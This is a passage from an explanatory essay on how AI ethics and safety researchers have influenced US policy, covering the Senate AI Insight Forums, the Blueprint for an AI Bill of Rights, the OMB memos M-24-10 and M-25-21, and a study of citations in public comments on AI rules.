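The four hosts, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, wrote that each forum was meant to include developers and users of AI, start-ups, academics, unions and civil rights leaders, who could challenge one another candidly. More than 150 experts took part, and the group later published their names and links to their written statements. Some critics of the industry saw value in the forums. Before the first one, Maya Wiley, head of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, said in Bloomberg Government's *Musk,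 Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* that it was an opportunity to bring together different perspectives. Julia Stoyanovich, director of New York University's Center for Responsible AI, was unhappy with the balance of the first forum but glad that later ones were more diverse. An attendee quoted in VentureBeat's *Insiders say latest closed-door Senate AI meeting was encouraging* described the second as a "good faith, bipartisan, constructive engagement".

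By a rough count of the lists, at least a dozen AI ethics researchers attended the forums, including Deborah Raji, Rumman Chowdhury, Arvind Narayanan, Mitchell and Stoyanovich. They outnumbered independent researchers known for their work on catastrophic risk, such as Russell, Bengio and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Nobody came from AI Now or DAIR, the institutes most critical of the industry's power.

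Speakers at the later forums reached fewer senators than those at the first, however. Not counting the hosts, Miller lists 11 senators who attended at least part of the two forums on 8 November, and only two at the eighth forum, on catastrophic risks. Congressional staff, who do much of the drafting, also came, but most senators heard the technology executives and almost no one else.

Time was also short at the fourth forum, on "high impact" uses such as lending, hiring and health care, where 16 guests shared two hours. Several people in the room told Tech Policy Press that a notable share of that time went to Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial recognition company Clearview AI. He described how Ukraine had used the company's software to identify Russian soldiers, and a labour leader replied that similar tools had helped to monitor workers and unmask protesters. Narayanan told senators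 that some products, such as software that judges job candidates from video, may not work for anyone, which is a different problem from bias. Dominique Harrison, a racial equity consultant, wanted to say more about discrimination in banking but ran out of time. Mitchell wrote "EVERYTHING" when Tech Policy Press asked her what else the forum should have covered.

The ninth forum, on national security, was the least balanced. Miller found two civil society groups, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Brennan Center for Justice, and one union among its 21 guests. Most of the others came from technology or defence companies, military posts or security think tanks. Company representatives asked the government to "make big bets on AI". The union's president, Matthew Biggs, objected that this meant spending billions of taxpayers' dollars and would need strict oversight. The ACLU and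 the Brennan Center criticised intelligence and defence agencies' exemptions from AI safeguards.

### The forum on doomsday scenarios

The eighth forum met on the morning of 6 December 2023. In *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, Schumer (2023) set aside an hour for long-term risks and another for solutions. He began by giving each of the 17 guests thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", informal terms for the probabilities that advanced AI will end in catastrophe or turn out well.

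Malo Bourgon, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how advanced AI might escape human control, gave a figure in double digits. In *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023), he argued that people should expect to lose control of the future to very capable AI. Russell rejected the question because the outcome depends on what people decide to do and should not be forecast like the weather. He also noticed that the guests who answered zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in AI. That pattern counts against the theory that companies promote fear of extinction to avoid regulation, although Russell did not say how the OpenAI and Anthropic representatives had answered. Attendees told Tech Policy Press that when someone raised the possibility that companies were using such fears for regulatory capture, the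 group quickly dismissed it.

The ethics researchers there included Janet Haven, the executive director of Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of AI. *Written Statement of Janet Haven* (Haven, 2023) stressed the institute's empirical research and its aim of a future "grounded in equity and human dignity". Haven also sat on the National AI Advisory Committee, which advises the federal government. Renée Cummings, a data scientist at the University of Virginia who works on AI ethics, began her *Written Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* (Cummings, 2023) by praising AI's "extraordinary, transformative power, and promise".

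According to the organisers' summary, which names no speakers, several participants said that work on existing harms would also prepare governments for long-term ones. Okezue Bell, the president of the advocacy group Fidutam, similarly told Tech Policy Press that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into much larger risks.

The forums are weak evidence that extinction warnings crowded present harms off the Senate's agenda. Only one of the nine was about catastrophe. Some guests found it surreal to hear p(doom) discussed in the Senate, but 17 thirty-second answers take less than nine minutes.

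### The roadmap and the shadow report

In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a 31-page policy roadmap. Its most specific proposal was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year. That figure came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body whose chair, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, attended two of the forums. The commission proposed it before the forums began, so they can at most have led senators to endorse it. The organisers reported that everyone at the second forum agreed with spending on that scale, which would include Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, two AI ethics researchers who had advised the White House.

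Most of the other proposals encouraged Senate committees to "consider" or "explore" a subject. Five days after the roadmap, Friends of the Earth published *Put the Public in the Driver’s Seat* (2024), a "shadow report" it wrote with AI Now, Color of Change, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) and nine other organisations. The report contains eleven demands and lists 206 publications in support of them, including Gender Shades and *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*. In the table below, AGI is artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.

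| Subject | Senate roadmap | Shadow report |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Find gaps in existing law; explore how AI affects groups differently | Counter bias; give affected communities power over whether and how AI is used |
| Personal data | A comprehensive privacy law that addresses data minimisation, or collecting no more than necessary | Legislate and enforce data minimisation |
| Workers | Consultation, retraining and study of job losses | Decision-making power for workers |
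| Public money | At least $32 billion a year for non-defence AI | Spending directed to public benefit |
| Market power | Help for start-ups | Full use of competition law against technology monopolies |
| Immigration | Easier entry for highly skilled workers | Protection from AI surveillance |
| Energy and climate | Voluntary surveys of data centres' energy use; lower energy costs | Prevent AI from undermining climate policy |
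| Advanced AI | Define AGI, assess its risks and decide when to require tests before release | None of the eleven demands |

The senators came closest to the ethics researchers on privacy, which had broad support at the forums from advocates, Mozilla and several companies. They were much vaguer on discrimination. They acknowledged that "some have concerns" about unequal effects, a phrase that the ACLU's Cody Venzke quoted as evidence of how little the senators had taken from the testimony. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, counted three uses of the word "bias" in the senators' roadmap, two of them in the appendix. Both comments appear in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024), a collection of responses to the roadmap.

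Individual proposals also appeared in the roadmap in weaker form. At the seventh forum, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, had asked for a law against opaque models in high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate, understandable model is possible. The roadmap's nearest equivalent was a suggestion that committees explore "if and when" to require explanations. Narayanan had proposed minimum performance standards for consequential decisions, but the roadmap suggested only case-by-case testing requirements for high-risk uses, "if necessary". AI safety proposals fared no better, since the senators left committees to work out when a developer should have to test a model before release. The roadmap also raised the possibility of export controls on powerful AI systems and of classifying some of them, as the government does with nuclear secrets. Matt Mittelsteadt of the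 Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, objected to both ideas as responses to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks".

Market power is the clearest omission. None of the nine forums was about competition, but two scholars who have co-written papers on it attended others. Ganesh Sitaraman, whose paper is on antimonopoly law and AI, came to the forum on privacy and liability. Anton Korinek, whose paper is on concentration in the AI market, came to the one on jobs. The shadow report cites both papers. The choice of topics probably mattered more here than the choice of guests. Kak and Myers West, AI Now's directors, warned that without attention to concentration, the $32 billion could further strengthen the companies that already own AI's infrastructure.

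Some of the shadow report's other complaints are overstated. It says the forum on high-impact uses included no critics of law enforcement technology, but one guest was Surya Mattu, co-author of *Machine Bias*, ProPublica's investigation of software that predicts who will commit crimes. The shadow report itself cites that investigation. It also says the senators left out AI's environmental effects, but they did discuss energy, though mostly as a cost. On the other hand, the report may understate the technology industry's share of participants. Its figure of 41% for all nine forums matches Miller's count after only six (44 of 108), before the industry-heavy session on national security.

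Schumer defended the roadmap as "balanced" between innovation and risk, according to Roll Call's *Senate AI road map potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). IBM's chief executive and the industry group Chamber of Progress praised it. Nelson and Venkatasubramanian, who had led or helped write the White House's AI Bill of Rights, were disappointed. Venkatasubramanian complained that the senators had chosen narrow technical work even though many guests had asked for broad sociotechnical research. Haven called the roadmap a "warmed-over white paper". Public Knowledge, a consumer rights group that had taken part, was less critical because it thought better-informed senators were worth having regardless of what the document said.

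The two sides held similar views on public investment in principle. In *Reading the "Shadow Report" on US AI Policy* (Hendrix, 2024), Nasser Eledroos of Color of Change acknowledged some alignment and said that racial justice and innovation could advance together. Myers West was more doubtful and wanted the government to ask first whether AI was the right tool for a task.

### What became law

AI Now's directors called the forums a "stalling tactic", and Cynthia Conti-Cook of the Surveillance Resistance Lab told Hendrix that companies had gained time during a crucial period when Congress could have acted. Schumer brought no AI bill to the Senate floor in the year between his first promise of AI legislation and the roadmap. But to show that the forums caused the delay, critics would need to identify a bill that could have passed without them. Republicans controlled the House, and most bills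 need 60 votes in the Senate, so a strong civil rights law for AI had poor prospects either way.

That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a comprehensive privacy law or general rules for AI. It also did not fund AI research at $32 billion a year, which was the largest goal of the industry's supporters. The law that most closely matches the roadmap is the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and makes doing so a crime. The working group had supported considering such a law, and Amy Klobuchar, one of the act's two main Senate sponsors, had attended several forums. But the cause already had broad support, and this sequence of events does not show that the forums produced the bill.

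### Witnesses since 2025

Republicans won control of the Senate in the 2024 election, which gave them the power to choose most witnesses at its hearings. In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing on winning the AI race. All four witnesses were company leaders, from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chipmaker AMD and the cloud computing firm CoreWeave.

Later that month Amba Kak of AI Now, which had been excluded from the forums, testified to a House subcommittee and argued against a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The other three witnesses came from the US Chamber of Commerce, a venture capital firm and the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. The minority party usually chooses a witness at such hearings, which probably explains why a critic like Kak was on the panel.

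In September 2025 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing on chatbots. No company testified, though its chair, Hawley, said that Meta and others had been invited. Three parents described how their children had died or harmed themselves after using chatbots, and the other witnesses came from Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, and the American Psychological Association. The hearing dealt directly with a present harm, but senators did not hear from the researchers who had spent years studying AI's social effects. Three hearings are too few to establish a trend, and this one would have looked more like the other two if the companies had accepted.

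## The White House, from the AI Bill of Rights to its reversal

AI ethics researchers in the executive branch had already written a set of rules while senators were still holding forums. The White House published their Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022 as voluntary guidance, and within eighteen months much of it was binding on federal agencies. The Trump administration replaced those requirements in 2025 but kept more of them than one would expect from its attacks on President Biden's AI policy.

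### Researchers in federal posts

Biden directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to develop technology policy that would promote equity. Alondra Nelson, a sociologist, became its deputy director for science and society. Two computer scientists who study algorithmic fairness, Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, joined as assistant directors.

Friedler, Venkatasubramanian and eleven other researchers had already proposed a "social impact statement", a public report on an algorithm's effects, in 2016. AI Now proposed impact assessments two years later. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2025) trace the federal rules back through this work to a 2014 statement on "big data" by civil rights groups. Both had a part in the success they describe. Friedler helped write the Blueprint and contributed to the rules that followed,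 and Selbst, a law professor, had called for impact assessments of police algorithms in 2017. However, much of their evidence consists of matching passages in public documents, which anyone can check.

Ethics researchers also had posts at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), where Meredith Whittaker, Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of AI Now advised the chair, Lina Khan. In August 2022 the FTC began work on a rule about commercial surveillance, but it had not finished it when Khan left in January 2025. It did more through enforcement. In December 2023 it barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years, because the company's software had wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The advisers' posts gave them unusually good access, but it is hard to credit them with particular decisions, because Khan was a well-known critic of technology companies before she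 hired them and all three had left by the time of the Rite Aid ban.

### The Blueprint's five principles

The Blueprint sets out five protections that people should have when an automated system affects their rights, their opportunities or their access to important services:

- **Safe and effective systems.** Developers should consult the people affected, test a system before release and monitor it afterwards.
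- **Algorithmic discrimination protections.** Systems should not treat people worse because of race, sex, disability or similar characteristics.
- **Data privacy.** People should have a say in how others use data about them.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them.
- **Human alternatives, consideration and fallback.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can correct a mistake.

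Under the first principle of the *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), as reproduced by Digital Policy Alert, developers should be prepared to abandon a system before release or withdraw one already in use.

At the launch, Nelson called the document "much more than a set of principles", according to MeriTalk's *White House Issues Blueprint for AI Bill of Rights*. The CHRO Association, which represents corporate personnel chiefs, quoted the disclaimer that it was "non-binding and does not constitute U.S. government policy" in *White House Issues “Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights”* (2022). The association also described a blueprint as a step back from the bill of rights the White House had first called for.

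The Blueprint's principles were hardly controversial. By 2019, researchers could compare 84 sets of AI principles, and more than half included transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. IBM, Google and Microsoft had all published their own. The Blueprint's technical companion was more distinctive because it described what each principle required in practice. For example, developers should compare a system with the human procedure it would replace and make sure it performs at least as well.

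### How parts of the Blueprint became binding

OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two months after the Blueprint, and many more people were soon asking the White House to do something about AI. Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 combined two sets of concerns, the first about safety and security. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilisation, to make developers tell the government when they were training models with more than 10^26 computing operations and share the results of safety tests. The order also dealt with the danger that AI could help someone make a biological weapon. In the same week, the administration announced an AI safety institute at the US standards agency.

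The other set of concerns came largely from AI ethics. Biden ordered the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how federal agencies operate, to set minimum practices for government AI that affects people's rights or safety, and he named the Blueprint as a source for them. The practices he listed included public consultation, checks for discrimination, notice that AI is in use, and human review of adverse decisions.

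Biden also told OMB to draw on a risk management framework from the standards agency, which would have allowed a much weaker rule because it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. An organisation with a high tolerance can follow the framework and do very little. OMB instead specified the effects on people that agencies had to guard against, as the Blueprint had.

OMB published a 26-page draft two days after the order, so its staff must have started writing before the order was issued. OMB received 208 written comments, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). In March 2024 it issued the final memo, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as M-24-10.

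Friedler and Selbst find that M-24-10 and the Blueprint use nearly the same language to define the systems they cover, based on those systems' effects on civil rights, equal opportunities and access to critical services. Both also call for testing that follows "domain-specific best practices, when available" and for a "fallback and escalation system" through which people can contest a decision. The shared wording is strong evidence that M-24-10 adopted language from the Blueprint, because officials who merely had similar ideas would have expressed them differently.

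M-24-10 was narrower than the Blueprint. The Blueprint had addressed companies as well as government, and covered any system that could "meaningfully impact" people. The memo bound only federal agencies, and only when a system's output was a "principal basis" for a decision or action. It also left out most of the Blueprint's privacy principle. Friedler and Selbst have heard that some officials thought the Privacy Act of 1974 already did everything necessary, and they note that a different part of OMB handles privacy.

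The memo also exempted intelligence agencies from the minimum practices. The ACLU warned that exceptions for "sensitive law enforcement" information could undermine the memo, and objected that it did not address abuses by state agencies, even those that receive federal money.

### One system under the 2024 memo

For example, software that scored applications for a disability benefit was "rights-impacting" if a federal agency's staff relied on the scores when they rejected people. The agency had until 1 December 2024 to do the following.

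The agency first had to write an impact assessment stating the software's purpose and expected benefit, with measurements where possible, and showing that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. The assessment also had to cover the quality of the data and the risks, especially to disadvantaged groups. The agency then had to test the software in conditions close to real use and have officials who had not helped develop it review the results.

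Separate checks dealt with discrimination. The agency had to find out whether the software was less accurate for some groups than for others. It also had to look for proxies, meaning data that stand in for a protected characteristic. An applicant's postcode, for instance, may reveal a lot about their race. The agency had to consult the communities affected, and if it could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the software for decisions.

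Other duties continued as long as the software was in use. The agency had to monitor the results, carry out a human review at least once a year, and train the staff who read the scores. It had to tell rejected applicants that AI had contributed to the decision and, if they had a right to appeal, how to appeal. Where practicable, it also had to offer them reconsideration by a human and let people opt out of the AI.

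An agency that missed the deadline had to stop using the software until it complied, unless it obtained an extension or a waiver. OMB could grant one extension of up to a year. The agency's chief AI officer, a post that the memo required, could waive a requirement after deciding in writing that meeting it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency normally had to publish a summary. OMB depended on agencies to judge themselves honestly, because there were no fines and its single technical office could not feasibly oversee the more than 2,000 uses of AI that agencies reported in 2024, as Friedler and Selbst point out.

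Agencies complied very unevenly. The Department of Veterans Affairs reported 229 uses of AI, of which 145 affected rights or safety, and it obtained extensions for almost all of these. Friedler and Selbst found thoughtful assessments of the few systems without extensions. Officials admitted, for example, that the performance of a model that predicts which veterans are at risk of suicide was getting worse and that clinicians might rely on it too much. The Department of Justice reported 140 uses that affected rights or safety and requested no extensions. It listed the key risks as "None" for every system in operation that it had to assess. These systems included facial and other biometric identification and ShotSpotter, which listens for gunfire and whose false alarms are well documented, including in a study that the department had funded.

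### What the 2025 memo kept

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he told OMB to revise M-24-10 within 60 days. OMB published the replacement, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), or M-25-21, on 3 April. The deadline for meeting the original requirements had passed only four months earlier, and most of the Veterans Affairs systems with extensions may never have had to meet them.

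M-25-21 merges "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI into one category, "high-impact" AI, which covers mostly the same systems. Many of the old safeguards still apply, under slightly different names.

| Safeguard | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to comply | Stop using the AI | Stop using the AI |
| Testing before use | Required, in conditions close to real use | Required, reflecting "expected real-world outcomes" |
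| Impact assessment | Required; show that AI suits the task better than alternatives | Required; compare AI with existing processes, add costs, and have an official sign to accept the risk |
| Independent review | Required | Required, within the agency |
| Discrimination | Check for proxies and gaps between groups; reduce unlawful discrimination and "harmful bias" | Describe data on protected groups; plan for and monitor possible violations of civil rights law |
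| Telling people about an adverse decision | Required | Removed |
| Human review and appeal | Required where practicable | Required "when appropriate" |
| Opting out of AI | Required where practicable | Removed, except in some pilots |
| Consultation | Consult affected communities and the public | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate |
| Small pilot programmes | No general exemption | Exempt if the chief AI officer approves |
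| Waivers | Written reasons, reported to OMB and summarised publicly | Essentially the same |

Friedler and Selbst call the continuity between the two memos "surprising". The chief AI officers, the public inventories of AI uses and the rule that agencies must stop using non-compliant systems all survived. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also sees similar elements in the two memos, but describes the newer one as more flexible and driven by the agencies. OMB cut the text from about 14,700 words to 9,700. Some deletions may have been simple editing, but others are harder to explain that way. The words "equity" and "bias" disappeared completely, and OMB removed election systems and a long list of education uses from the purposes it presumes to need safeguards.

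In the disability example, the agency would still have to test the software, assess its effects and offer an appeal when appropriate. But it would no longer have to tell a rejected applicant that software had contributed to the decision. The appeal right is therefore weaker than the new memo suggests, because people rarely contest the use of software they don't know about.

The narrower treatment of discrimination also matters because the administration changed its view of what is unlawful. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a policy that looks neutral can be illegal if it harms one group disproportionately without a good enough reason. If software that never sees an applicant's race discriminates, it usually does so in this way. In an April 2025 order, Trump declared that the doctrine "violates our Constitution". An official who accepts that position could find large gaps between groups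 in the benefit software's results and conclude that the agency has nothing to correct.

The administration's main reason for these changes was speed. Trump made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". OMB wrote that agencies should "lessen the burden of bureaucratic restrictions" so that taxpayers would get better services sooner. It also wanted precautions to be proportionate to the risk. According to a White House fact sheet quoted by MeriTalk, chief AI officers would become "change agents and AI advocates" instead of "overseeing layers of bureaucracy".

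The extensions at Veterans Affairs give this argument some support, since a department that took the requirements seriously could not meet most of them in eight months. They also support having the requirements, since some of the systems given extensions were presumably already in use without the tests. OMB wrote that rapid innovation must not come "at the expense of the American people" and gave agencies a new deadline of April 2026, so it did not reject safeguards in principle.

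### The order on "woke AI"

In July 2025 Trump signed an order called Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government. It requires large language models that agencies buy to be ideologically neutral and "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and admitting uncertainty. Its main example of an ideology that distorts AI is diversity, equity and inclusion, and it lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts involved. Many AI ethics researchers regard these as real phenomena that they need to measure. A company that violates the order's requirements can lose its contract and have to pay for removing its model.

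The administration could point to a real failure in February 2024, when Google's Gemini produced images of historical figures, such as America's founders, with the wrong race or sex. Google apologised. Margaret Mitchell argued in Time that the company had done too little ethics work, because its developers had not thought through the different things people might ask for. A request for a picture of a doctor, for example, calls for different treatment from a request for a picture of an eighteenth-century president.

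Neutrality is also difficult to define. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* had pointed out that text from the web over-represents some people's views, so a model trained on it will favour those views even if its developers don't intervene. OMB's guidance of December 2025 relied mainly on paperwork, telling agencies to ask vendors for documents such as model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model's intended uses, test results and limits. Mitchell, Gebru and their colleagues had proposed model cards in 2019, partly to reveal differences in performance between groups. Federal purchasing thus adopted a tool from AI ethics research under an order that conflicts with much of what the field stands for.

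### Looser application in 2026

Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to implement M-25-21's minimum practices. Wilkinson, in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*, asked 28 agencies what they had done. Some had met the requirements, others were still working on them, and a few appeared to have missed the deadline.

Some agencies reduced their compliance work by reclassifying systems. FedScoop found that the Department of Energy had decided two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory were no longer high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. That may well have been right, because office assistants are seldom used to make important decisions. But the new memo, M-25-21, made such reclassifications easier. Under M-24-10, only the chief AI officer could remove a system from the list of presumed cases, after a documented risk assessment,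 and had to report the removal to OMB within 30 days. Under M-25-21, another official can do it by notifying the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB sees the reasons if it asks.

The "principal basis" test also gives agencies a lot of discretion. OMB presumes that AI used for hiring and pre-employment screening is high-impact if it is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside the category (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*). Yet if software ranks 2,000 applicants and a recruiter has time to read only the top 50, the software has in effect rejected 1,950 people, even though a human makes the final choice.

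In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement in its AI policy, including bans on particular uses. Wilkinson (2026), in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, reported that the provision alarmed experts. OMB's own waivers cover only the minimum practices and require a risk assessment of the specific system. Staff shortages may also weaken the safeguards. M-25-21 requires human oversight of high-impact AI, but an Agriculture Department technology official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, according to Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*.

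### Did ethics and safety researchers both lose?

In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which ended the reporting requirement for the largest models and the instruction to draw on the Blueprint. Ethics researchers appeared to have lost influence, but safety researchers arguably lost more at first, because nothing replaced the reporting requirement, while much of the ethics researchers' work survived in OMB memo M-25-21.

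The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for research on interpreting and controlling AI systems, and for tests of whether the most capable models threaten national security. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* that a presidential memo of June 2026 told security agencies to adopt AI faster and work more closely with AI companies, but also to protect frontier models from foreign adversaries. By August the government was working out guardrails for advanced AI with the companies, and in September the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an industry accord. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president presented these as a way of working with companies instead of regulating them.

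The White House is paying attention to advanced AI again, mostly as a matter of security, but that does not establish that safety researchers have regained influence. Tucker (2026) reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the guardrails remain confidential. Outsiders cannot tell whether independent researchers shaped them or companies mostly wrote their own terms. AI ethics researchers are in nearly the opposite position, because some of their safeguards still bind agencies while the administration rejects the concern with equity that led to them.

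### Why executive action was easy to undo

A president can revoke a predecessor's executive order, and a new budget director can replace an old one's memo, without a vote in Congress. Nelson, Venkatasubramanian and Friedler got their ideas into government quickly because they did not need a vote either. Congress passed so little AI legislation in those years that they would probably have achieved nothing by waiting for a statute.

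The parts with some basis in statute were harder to remove. The AI in Government Act of 2020 requires OMB to give agencies guidance on AI, including on how to reduce discriminatory effects. A 2022 law requires the inventories and refers to AI principles that Trump issued in 2020. The administration could therefore rewrite M-24-10, but it could not leave agencies without a memo. The duty to notify rejected applicants and the right to opt out had no such basis in statute, and the administration removed both.

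Statutes don't explain everything that survived, since Congress had not specified the impact assessments or the rule about stopping non-compliant systems in such detail. Friedler and Selbst think any government that uses AI on this scale needs an instrument that turns general principles into instructions, whichever party is in charge. Some of the same people also worked under both administrations. Lynne Parker, who helped lead the White House science office when M-25-21 came out, had worked on AI there under both Trump and Biden. Rewriting a long technical document from scratch also takes a lot of work.

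Newer rules are no more secure than Biden's. In autumn 2026 the government's main purchasing agency issued a long-awaited contract clause on AI as a "deviation", which departs from procurement regulations without amending them. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, reported that some people who had commented on the draft were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice. A later administration could withdraw it just as easily. By contrast, the 2020 law requires agencies to publish plans for complying with OMB's AI guidance every two years until 2036, though each president's OMB can decide what that guidance contains.

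## Public comments to US agencies on AI rules

Researchers without a White House post can make their case to the executive branch by answering an agency's call for public comments. Anyone can send a comment, whereas senators chose who testified at their hearings and who sat in their closed forums. Agencies also publish most of the comments they receive, so outsiders can tally who supplied what evidence.

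### How an agency takes comments

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the procedure for public comments. An agency that wants to make a binding rule first publishes a proposal in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and usually collects comments through regulations.gov. The act, as quoted on the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act* page, lets "interested persons" submit "written data, views, or arguments", and they need no credentials or invitation. The agency must consider the comments and then publish the final rule with a statement of its purpose.

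An agency must also answer the important comments it receives. Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, points out that the Administrative Procedure Act does not explicitly require a reply. Courts long treated replying as part of reasoned decision-making, and in 2015 the Supreme Court called it a procedural duty. A court may therefore strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection, but the agency can reject the objection if it gives good reasons.

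Agencies can make many decisions about AI without seeking public comment. *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026), from Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program, lists exceptions for agency management, grants, benefits, contracts and general statements of policy. OMB's memos on how agencies manage their own AI probably qualify. An agency can also skip comments if it finds "good cause".

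Agencies also often issue requests for information before they propose a rule. Because the duty to respond covers only rulemaking, an agency can collect the answers and never explain what it did with them. In February 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, asked about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The request had nine main questions with 52 sub-questions and allowed five weeks for replies. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, counted 326 comments, including 241 from individuals, 30 from companies, 25 from universities and research groups, and 17 from nonprofits. In its report, NTIA acknowledged the comments but did not show how they had influenced it. Australia's government did better after a similar consultation in 2023, publishing a response that linked public concerns to planned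 measures, such as a temporary expert group.

### Who supplies the evidence

The most detailed study of comments on AI is *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), in which Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues looked for signs of information capture. This happens when an industry gains control over regulators through the volume and complexity of the technical information it gives them.

Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register and chose 40 dockets (each the file for a single proposed rule or request) from ten agencies. All were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets had drawn 13,698 comments. The researchers discarded 10,452 that were under two pages long, mostly from individuals, and then removed supplementary attachments, files without readable text and near-identical letters from mass campaigns, which left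 2,664. One of their regressions covers all of these comments but lists only 26 dockets, so the other 14 apparently contributed nothing to the results.

To test how well software could find citations, the team marked 4,813 pieces of citation text by hand in 101 comments and compared them with what a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, extracted from the same comments. About 80% to 82% of the model's extractions were correct, and it found 81% to 90% of what people had marked. Simple rules then sorted most sources by type, and a second model, Claude Opus 5, searched the web to identify the rest. The researchers checked 623 of its confident answers and found 620 correct. Sorting the organisations was harder, and the software got 84 of 100 test cases right. These errors are more likely to have blurred differences between groups than to have created them, unless they fell mainly on one group.

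The final data contain 26,540 citations, of which 54% are to websites, 20% to research articles, 19% to government sources and 6% to laws and court cases. The main regression estimates how many sources a comment cites, adjusting for its length, the organisation's citation habits and the docket's subject. A business comment of typical length has about 4.0 citations. The last column is that number multiplied by each group's ratio.

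| Commenter | Citations relative to business (95% confidence interval) | Citations in a comment of typical length |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.40 (1.74 to 3.32) | 9.6 |
| Civil society | 2.32 (1.83 to 2.95) | 9.3 |
| Government body | 2.15 (1.29 to 3.59) | 8.6 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.67 (1.33 to 2.08) | 6.7 |
| Business | 1.00 | 4.0 |
| Individual | 0.62 (0.48 to 0.79) | 2.5 |

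The gap is much wider for research articles. Universities cite them at 7.84 times the business rate according to the paper's text, or 8.16 times according to its figure, a minor discrepancy given the confidence interval of 4.56 to 14.60. A typical business cites one research article for every four comments it sends, while a typical university cites about two per comment.

Tran and colleagues conclude there is little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators. Their data do rule out one simple version of that idea, in which companies overwhelm agencies with scholarly references. But the regression holds comment length constant, and information capture depends partly on length. A comment twice as long has about 2.4 times as many citations, so a business could match a university's total by writing twice as much. Businesses were also the largest group of commenters.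 And citation counts exclude information with no published source, such as a company's description of how its own model works, which may be what the agency most needs and is least able to check.

Trade associations further complicate the comparison because they often represent the same businesses but cite legal sources at 3.33 times the rate businesses do. A business can send a short, informal comment and leave the legal argument to its association.

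Tran and colleagues had expected companies to favour their own work, as food companies have done in public health consultations. Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation at least once, but 54.8% of all the self-citations came from just 38 of them: 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. Universities' own work made up 40.3% of the research articles they cited, compared with 15.6% for businesses. These figures, from a table in the paper, contradict its discussion section, where Tran and colleagues write that businesses most often refer to their own research. Companies stood out only for how often they cited their own preprints, which are papers released before peer review. Preprints made up 64.1% of businesses' references to their own research, compared with 38.5% for universities.

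The study's categories do not separate AI ethics researchers from other commenters. A university comment could come from a sociologist who studies welfare software or an engineer who wants more computing power. So the study is good evidence that universities and civil society make serious use of public comments, but it cannot show how much of the evidence they submit concerns present harms.

### Issue advocates and honest brokers

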